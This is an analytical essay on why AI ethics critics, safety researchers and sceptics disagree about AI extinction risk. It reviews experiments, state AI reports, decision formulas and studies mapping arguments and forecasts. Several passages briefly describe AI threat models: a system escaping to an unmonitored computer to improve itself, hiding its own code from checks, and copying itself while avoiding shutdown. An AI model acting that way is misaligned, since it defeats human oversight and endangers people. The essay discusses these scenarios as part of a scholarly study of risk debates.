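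An ethics critic can accept that extinction would be terrible and still put people already harmed first. If a family loses its income because of a faulty fraud-detection program, the harm is certain and a particular office owes the family a remedy. Adding up expected deaths ignores that obligation. It also lets a small risk to everyone repeatedly outweigh the claims of the same poor or marginalised people. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly criticises wealthy groups in the global North, describing their focus on existential risk as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The article questions who gets to call existential risk the most important risk, but does not dismiss it.

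People also disagree about who should decide what AI is for. The AI Now Institute points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Someone who thinks the public should choose AI's purpose would object to that definition even if the system were safe.

Official consultations can have the same problem. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of 18 AI committees set up by US states. New Jersey's committee called for public engagement, but 19 of its 35 outside participants came from industry and only three represented civic groups. The 18 reports largely left out the option of slowing or refusing AI.

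### Gebru and Torres against longtermism

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known attack on the values behind AI safety. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism (using technology to enhance humans) and six related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism. On DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the motives for building AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

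Part of Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't depend on the link to eugenics. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they argue that engineers can test a product only if they know what it is for. Nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined use. They therefore want developers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. Many safety researchers would agree that general systems are hard to test.

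In *Against longtermism*, Torres, a former longtermist, calls the philosophy "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system" in the world. Torres argues that longtermists would regard the deaths of 8 billion people as a smaller tragedy than the loss of trillions who would never be born, and that people who believe this might neglect or harm the living to protect an imagined paradise.

The writer Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that members of the supposed bundle disagree sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. Brennan also argues that concern for future people is ordinary, since much of the case for limiting climate change depends on it, and that large effective altruist funders support charities for people alive today as well.

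Brennan's most important reply is that people who fear AI generally expect it to become dangerous within decades. Extinction would then kill people alive now, so the prospect is alarming even without counting future generations. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, which implies more than 800 million expected deaths among today's population.

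Longtermism matters most when the risk is tiny or too distant to threaten people now alive. Suppose a project would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It would prevent 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, which is reason enough to support it. If the project lowered the risk by only one in a billion, it would prevent eight expected deaths. Someone who also counted a trillion future people would add another 1,000 lives and might reach a different decision.

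Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is factual and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is mostly right about longtermism but too strong as a claim about values in general. Two people who both ignore future generations could still disagree about whether a 1% risk to everyone matters more than a certain injustice to some. But different values don't always lead to different policies. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

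### The distraction argument as a claim about cause and effect

People who make the distraction argument believe that present harms should come first, and that these harms would receive more concern, money or regulation if people talked less about extinction. The second claim is empirical, and showing that extinction gets a lot of attention isn't enough to prove it. That attention might otherwise have gone to subjects unrelated to AI, or it might have made people more interested in all of AI's dangers.

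Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the argument into parts. Critics say that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer public debate towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

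The argument also needs a further premise, that these effects take attention away from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates about their industries, and they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

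They accept some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might spend a safety budget on cleaning up training data, which could do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Their evidence is mainly examples they chose. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on existential risk since 2015. Examples of politicians acting on present harms also can't show how much more those politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

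### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Experiments can deal with that last problem by showing warnings about extinction to some people and not to others. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments online for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Of the 10,800 participants, 3,000 Americans took part in the first experiment in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second in May, and 4,800 Americans in the third in June.

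Participants in one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

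| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (*p* = 0.051) |
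| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and a few of so many would probably look significant by chance.

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, as expected. Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or hardly changed, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from it. In every group of the third study, participants also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

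Only one result favours the distraction argument, the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. It did not recur in the larger third study, so it may have been chance. But the third study had no British participants, and each person rated all the statements about each type of outcome instead of just one, so it was not an exact repeat. The paper's title is therefore a little too definite. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

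The experiments also test only one version of the argument. Participants read a handful of headlines once, which can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. They could rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose among them. Ethics critics are mostly concerned with legislators, funders and company executives, and an official's agenda can change even if public opinion doesn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions.

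### Where the money and the policy attention went

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasise tangible social harms, such as misuse and misinformation, more than researchers do, so news coverage doesn't suggest that extinction has displaced all other concerns. Talking about extinction also may not be a very effective way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of these researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they were looking for messages that mobilise people.

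There is little evidence that existential risk work has diverted money from work on present harms. The Future of Life Institute has received over $600 million, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), far more than any ethics organisation discussed here is known to have received. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so DAIR's funding from Ford did not shrink after the extinction statement of May 2023. To show diversion, critics would need evidence that donors to existential risk work would otherwise have funded work on present harms.

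The state committees that Migineishvili and colleagues studied show more clearly what policymakers pay attention to. The table compares the committees' reports with research papers from human–computer interaction and related fields.

| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 16% |
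| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

There were only 18 reports, so 16% is three of them. Still, none discussed rogue AI, so the state committees clearly did not focus on it at the expense of discrimination. They did largely neglect concentrated power and the environment, two of the ethics critics' other main subjects, but rogue AI can't have displaced those subjects within reports that never mention it.

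By contrast, Britain's 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park emphasised existential risk, and the second *International AI Safety Report* left bias, privacy and copyright mainly to other organisations. This is the best evidence here for the distraction argument, although Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports with approval that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of early 2025. If concern about existential risk had been crowding out present harms, this shift should have made room for them. Yet around the same time, the Trump administration began dismantling the previous government's AI policies, which had covered bias, fraud and job losses, because it saw them as barriers to innovation. An election caused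 much of that change, so one episode can't settle the matter. But it suggests that both causes may lose out more to governments' desire for faster growth and an advantage over other countries than to each other.

### Who has to prove what?

Researchers who care equally about everyone can still disagree about how much evidence should precede action. In ordinary science, whoever claims a new effect has to support the claim, and everyone else may assume the effect doesn't exist until an experiment shows it. This standard keeps many false results out of textbooks. A mainstream academic who applies it to extinction will ask for a specific account of how AI would cause the disaster, with evidence for each step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* applies the standard to policy, arguing that unprecedented international concern needs "a correspondingly strong argument".

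Many safety researchers take their standard of proof from engineering or medicine. The burden of proof for a new medicine is on the company, which has to show that the drug is acceptably safe before selling it. These researchers think AI developers should likewise have to show that they can control a very capable system before they build it.

The philosopher Huw Price, who had earlier joined Matthew Connelly in replying to Nature's editorial, defends this second approach in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He borrows an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments investigate many people who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Both take evidence seriously, but they require different amounts of it because different mistakes do the most harm in each.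 Price infers that anyone, even an expert, needs an exceptionally strong case to set aside a risk of extinction.

Some of the difference comes from disagreement about what counts as evidence. In one forecasting study, people concerned about AI were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful. Someone can hold either view regardless of how much they value future generations.

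Some ethics critics disagree with mainstream academics about standards of proof. Many want a demonstrated mechanism by which AI could cause extinction, but they also want developers to justify their products. Migineishvili and colleagues recommend considering the precautionary principle, which would require promoters of a technology to show that its benefits justify its spread. Ethics critics and safety researchers could therefore both support requiring tests before release, though for different reasons.

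Either standard of proof can become impossible to meet. Only the disaster itself would fully demonstrate that AI can permanently escape human control. Nobody can prove that a new kind of system will never do harm, so strictly requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. People therefore have to act on partial evidence, and their decisions depend on whether they consider it worse to overestimate the risk or to underestimate it.

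### One probability, two decisions

Suppose Ines and Omar both think there is a 5% chance that the next generation of AI will cause a catastrophe. They are deciding whether to support a two-year pause, which they assume would prevent it. They could make two mistakes. If they carry on and the danger is real, they have missed a warning, at a cost *M*. If they pause and the danger is not real, they have acted on a false alarm, at a cost *F*. With a probability of catastrophe *p*, pausing has the lower expected cost when

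*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Ines counts future generations, so she considers a missed warning especially terrible. Omar counts only people alive today, and he also expects a pause to delay new medicines and help the largest companies. The units in the table are arbitrary.

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed warning, *M* | 100 | 50 |
| Cost of a false alarm, *F* | 1 | 5 |
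| Expected cost of carrying on | 5 | 2.5 |
| Expected cost of pausing | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Pausing is better if the risk exceeds | 1.0% | 9.1% |

Ines supports the pause and Omar opposes it, and both are consistent. More research on the probability would resolve their disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate below 1% or above 9.1%. They might make more progress by discussing how much harm a pause would do, which is partly a factual question.

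The decision also depends on how likely the pause is to work. If it had only a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe, Ines's expected loss from pausing would rise to 5.45, slightly more than from carrying on, and she would oppose it too.

A precaution needs much less evidence when a false alarm would do little harm. If the loss from a false alarm were only 0.01, as it might be for a modest research programme, both would support the programme at any risk above about 0.02%, provided it worked. This may help explain why 70% of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's 2023 survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but only 35% preferred slower progress. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%.

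The formula also shows a problem with Price's principle, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. As *M* grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so anyone who describes a large enough disaster could demand almost any precaution. Price answers that decision-makers should rely on experts to judge which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, though the second answer works only if those probabilities are informative about the risk.

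### Separating belief from plausibility

A probability such as 5% doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A casino can calculate a 5% chance from the design of a roulette wheel, while a researcher may say "5%" about AI because nothing seems certain. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes showing this difference by separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it and counting the rest as ignorance.

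Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The **belief** in rolling a star is 1/6, the part that the evidence directly supports. The **plausibility** is 4/6, the most that the evidence allows, because all three hidden sides could have stars. If asked for a probability, the person might reasonably say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star. That single number doesn't show that half of the die is unknown.

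For AI, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, plausibility is 1 − *N*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C* / (*C* + *N*). In the forecasting study mentioned above, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could, in principle, have had exactly the same belief:

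| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

In this invented case, the 250-fold gap comes entirely from how much evidence each group thinks it has *against* a catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this is true of the real groups, because their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them the questions needed to find out.

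The distinction between belief and plausibility also makes the dispute over the burden of proof more precise. Someone who wants a demonstrated mechanism is close to acting on belief, while someone who wants a demonstration of safety is close to acting on plausibility. For the concerned group, belief is 0.05% and plausibility is 99.85%, so only plausibility exceeds Ines's threshold of 1%. Two people could therefore accept all of these figures and still disagree about whether to act. Neither number is enough on its own, since plausibility is close to 100% for any disaster that nobody has studied.

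Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. He concedes that the answers would still be attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had more practice with probabilities.

Combining several experts' answers is harder still. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined belief in one rises to 32%. If the experts are instead 85% and 80% certain that no catastrophe will happen, their combined belief in one falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on the method. A policymaker who hears only "15%" and "20%" can't tell which of these the experts mean.

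## Where do the arguments part when traced premise by premise?

People who disagree about AI risk often don't know which premises divide them. Two research teams tried to find out by tracing real arguments back to their premises. One used language models to analyze hundreds of podcast interviews, and the other paid 22 people to argue with each other for two months. In both projects, people who disagreed about extinction mostly had different views of what will happen and why. Disagreements about what matters seemed less important, though neither team set out to compare safety researchers with ethics critics.

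### How to take an interview apart

The September 2026 version of the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, apart from two that they could not obtain. The episodes came out between April 2018 and March 2026. Most last two or three hours, which gives guests time to explain their reasons. At every stage, two language models (DeepSeek and Claude) do the work separately, and a third (GPT-4.1) compares their answers and decides. The stages are as follows:

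1. The models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They extract each conclusion and the premises behind it, and label every premise as a current fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. They also add premises that the guest never stated but that the argument needs.
3. They mark each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, and pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic.
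4. For each pair, they ask whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair doesn't count as a disagreement.
5. In the remaining pairs, they look for divergences, which are incompatible claims about the same point.
6. They decide which divergences are roots. If settling one point would make another disagreement disappear, the second is not a root.

Koçak and colleagues used the models to identify 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one. They removed 40 of the 9,222 pairs because both conclusions came from the same guest. The models classified 7,526 (82%) of the remaining 9,182 pairs as conflicting. The guests in a pair may never have met, and they may have spoken years apart.

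Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with the models' summaries, not with the interviews, and they didn't check the later stages, where the models agreed less. For about a quarter of the final divergences on existential risk, at least one of the two working models had missed the conflict.

Guests stated about 91% of their factual premises but only 57% of their value premises, and the language models had to infer the rest. Koçak and colleagues regard this inference as a strength, since a search for explicit statements would have missed the unstated values. But much of the evidence about values therefore consists of the models' guesses about what guests took for granted.

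### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

The comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy breaks LeCun's argument into 15 premises. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, starting with systems about as clever as a cat, which would let engineers add safeguards at each stage. He compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining designs over decades rather than by discovering a general principle of safety beforehand.

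Yampolskiy's argument has eight premises. He thinks guaranteeing safety forever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more. A system that can rewrite itself makes this even harder, because it could store parts of its code where nobody is checking.

The models found seven divergences between the two men, of which three were roots:

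| Question | Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge step by step. | Systems will keep improving, modify themselves and encounter malicious people. |
| Can good AI systems contain rogue ones? | Cause | Many developers will have AI, and the good systems can fight the bad. | An existential failure leaves no second chance. |
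| Does the history of technology offer reassurance? | Fact | People have always found countermeasures. | That history doesn't apply to failures that nobody can undo. |

The models treated the other four divergences, including the clash between the turbojet and perpetual motion machine analogies, as consequences of the first root. This is debatable because Yampolskiy's point about bugs doesn't depend on speed. A system that improves slowly could still contain a fatal flaw after a hundred years. He could accept LeCun's forecast of gradual progress and still reject the claim that safeguards will hold.

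Counting roots isn't enough to show what people disagree about most. If guests mention many facts, some disagreements will be about facts simply because there are so many to dispute. Koçak and colleagues therefore calculate a baseline for each pair:

expected share of a type = premises of that type in both arguments / all premises in both arguments.

Of the 23 premises LeCun and Yampolskiy have between them, 12 are facts (52%), seven are causes (30%), three are forecasts (13%) and one is a definition (4%). Their root disagreements are split equally among facts, causes and forecasts. Facts therefore make up a smaller share of their root disagreements than of their premises, and forecasts make up a larger share.

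Neither man's argument contains a value premise, so this comparison could hardly have revealed a clash of values. Koçak and colleagues are surely right, though, that both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

The arguments may part at their conclusions. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Airline passengers accept both claims about flying, and someone could accept both about AI if they were willing to live with a small remaining risk of extinction. How much risk people should accept depends partly on values and partly on who has to prove what.

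The difference in standards of proof is more obvious between Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Andreessen calls arguments for existential risk untestable and self-contradictory. He finds it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to blindly follow a badly worded rule. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which a system finds a security flaw, escapes to an unmonitored computer and improves itself there.

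The models traced the disagreement to two questions, whether such arguments have any testable content and whether the escape story makes sense. They labelled the first a disagreement about facts and the second a disagreement about causes. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't include a separate one for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Some of the disagreements they count under "facts" and "causes" are therefore about standards of proof, and nobody has counted how many.

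### Existential risk, jobs and AI companions

Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to three debates. The table gives each type's average share of root disagreements, with the baseline in brackets.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
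| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, about two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. Factual premises were the most common kind but led to only half as many root disagreements as expected. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would leave no place for people. Optimists most often argued that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon. Others argued that AI would lack the drive to dominate because it is designed rather than evolved.

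The number of pairs makes these results look more precise than they are. The existential-risk pairs all come from 193 conclusions, so one guest's argument can appear in about a hundred pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions instead of treating every pair as independent. Causes still came out 6 to 17 percentage points above the baseline and forecasts 11 to 19 points, so both results are fairly secure.

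The result for values is less secure. When Koçak and colleagues counted all divergences, values made up 16.1%, close to the 16.6% expected from the baseline. The share fell to 11.1% only when they counted roots alone. Guests therefore disagreed about values roughly as often as expected, but the models tended to classify these disagreements as following from something else. The same kind of classification looks doubtful in the LeCun and Yampolskiy comparison.

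The debate about jobs is mainly about forecasts. Past machines destroyed some jobs and created others, and the guests disagree about whether AI will do the same. Only 37% of the opposing pairs really conflicted. In one that did, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect many jobs to disappear, but Altman thinks AI will make society much richer, while Dalio wants governments to treat automation as an emergency.

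Two of the four root disagreements between Altman and Dalio are about causes. Altman expects the gains to spread and new jobs to appear, while Dalio expects the gains to concentrate and the damage to last unless governments act. The other two are about values, such as whether a change that helps people on average but hurts many of them calls for urgent action.

In the companionship debate, only 26% of opposing pairs conflicted, because optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that 80% of conversations with its AI companion make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute any such figure, but he preferred real human contact and disliked the idea of AI replacing it. Every divergence between the two was about values. Across the whole debate, the root disagreements were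 about values and definitions slightly more often than the baseline predicts, but the sample was small enough that this could be chance.

### A tournament and an experiment in persuasion

Podcast guests can't reply to arguments that other guests make in separate episodes. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI to see whether discussion would change their minds.

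The first attempt, from June to October 2022, was the tournament in which AI experts gave extinction a higher probability than superforecasters did. The median expert also gave a higher probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at 12% compared with the median superforecaster's 2.13%. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

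The groups disagreed less about the near future. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, and both dates proved too late.

Some readers thought the participants hadn't spent enough time on AI or hadn't heard the best arguments, so the Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. They published the results in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

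In the tournament, the sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

Participants debated on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On each call, they had to summarise the other person's view and look for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists.

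The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual, covering extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people survived under the permanent control of machines would not count.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 subject experts | 11 safety and generalist researchers |
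| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The arguments themselves had little effect on the forecasts. After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which the definition left out.

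These sceptics had spent about two working weeks on the case for concern, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group could summarise the other's main arguments well. This is good evidence that they weren't sceptical simply because they didn't know the case. For people like these, unfamiliarity explains much less of the disagreement than Severin Field's survey suggested it might for AI experts in general.

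Lack of agreement is not unusual in projects of this kind, known as adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers who had taken part in one were asked whether anybody's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described a change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

### Which outcome needs many things to happen?

The sceptics thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. One member of the concerned group used similar reasoning for the opposite conclusion, arguing that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left this argument out of their account of the concerned group's views.

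Both arguments multiply the probabilities of a series of steps. Suppose an outcome requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance. The probability that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That is the probability of extinction if extinction requires all five steps, but if survival requires them, the probability of extinction is about 97%. The estimate therefore depends on which outcome a person expects if nothing special happens.

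The groups started from different expectations. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes survival the normal outcome. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Neither argument is conclusive, because sudden changes do happen and AI systems differ from a species that has to hunt for food.

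This may also help explain why the concerned group relied more on long theoretical arguments. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. If so, the difference comes less from how the two groups think in general than from how much each has to explain in this debate.

### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about existential catastrophe if it happened.

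The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without one, the concerned group would become slightly less worried.

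Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, knowing the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Knowing the answer to any other near-term question would not reduce it much more.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a small figure. Let *p* be a person's present estimate of the chance of catastrophe and *c* the chance that some piece of evidence turns up. If the estimate would become *p*₁ with the evidence and *p*₀ without it, a consistent person must satisfy

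*p* = *c* *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) *p*₀.

For a sceptic with *p* = 0.1%, evidence strong enough to raise the estimate to 1% has at most a 10% chance of turning up. If it had a 20% chance, *p* would already be at least 0.2%. People who are confident and consistent therefore can't expect to change their minds by much. The 5% is an average over what participants expected to happen, and a surprise could move them much further.

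The two groups also wanted to know different things. New weapons capable of causing extinction or real examples of AI systems seeking power would have worried the sceptics. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment and about war between major powers. Some popular questions made no difference to the median person in either group, including whether AI speeds up American economic growth before 2030 and whether governments require companies to test their models.

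One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became more worried, and concerned participants if respected alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect their peers to have good reasons. It could also be deference. Either way, evidence may persuade more people if it first persuades someone they trust.

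### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would do humanity severe damage over the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Severe damage included extinction, the loss of half the population, or human well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 10.

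Both groups also expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as intelligence, and a long list of tasks would still need people.

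The thousand-year question changed both the period and the list of harms, so the answers don't show that the groups disagree only about timing. A sceptic who thinks AI could make people miserable but not extinct would give a higher answer to that question even if the period were the same. On a separate question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%. Widening the definition of catastrophe only as far as mass death therefore removes little of the disagreement, though nobody tested the time span and the other harms separately.

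Forecasts for the year 3000 also deserve little trust. Most research on forecasting skill covers events less than two years away, and several participants stressed how uncertain their long-term estimates were.

Rosenberg and colleagues identified four expectations behind the groups' dispute about this century: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. All four are forecasts or causal beliefs, which is consistent with the podcast study.

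People who disagreed about the probability didn't always disagree about what to do. One sceptic said "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high".

### Optimists and pessimists are not ethics and safety

Koçak and colleagues cite the Institute's project as independent support for their finding that values play a small part. They argue that two months of debate was ample time for hidden values to emerge. But participants were trying to agree on a probability, and two people with the same beliefs about the world should give the same probability even if they care very differently about future generations. The project was therefore poorly suited to finding disagreements about values, though well suited to finding those about forecasts and causes.

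The participants weren't typical of the three groups either. Nine of the 11 sceptics were generalist forecasters, so their views are weak evidence of why a machine learning professor might disagree with a safety researcher. The median estimate in Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI authors was 5%, which would have been too high for the sceptic group and too low for the concerned group.

The podcast includes more academics, but Fridman chose the guests, and the ethics critics' subjects received uneven attention. Of the 3,215 topic labels that the models assigned to guests' conclusions, 50 were for bias and discrimination and 138 for concentrated power, compared with 209 for existential risk.

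Four guests made the ethics critics' argument that the real danger from AI is that it worsens existing problems such as bias, fraud and inequality, and that talk of superintelligence is speculative. The study counts this argument as optimistic because it is optimistic about extinction risk. Sorting guests into optimists and pessimists can therefore group someone who thinks AI is already doing serious harm with someone who thinks it will do almost none.

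However, an argument about social harm needn't be about values. Ethics critics write a lot about work, yet values made up an even smaller share of the root disagreements in the jobs debate than in the extinction debate. Ethics critics' disputes with safety researchers could also depend heavily on questions of cause and effect, such as whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another.

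The method is especially likely to miss disagreements about priorities. Koçak and colleagues told the models not to count a difference of emphasis as a conflict, since one person can believe that both extinction and discrimination are real dangers. This rule makes sense for finding contradictions, but it excludes many cases in which people accept the same dangers and disagree about which should come first.

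In one pair from the jobs debate, Andrew Ng argued that talk of aligning AGI distracts people from immediate problems such as lost jobs, while the economist Paul Krugman argued that automation is no worse a threat now than in the past. The models classified the conclusions as conflicting but found no conflicting premises, because Krugman was discussing what automation does and Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention. The pair therefore wasn't counted as a disagreement about values, although Ng's argument centred on priorities.

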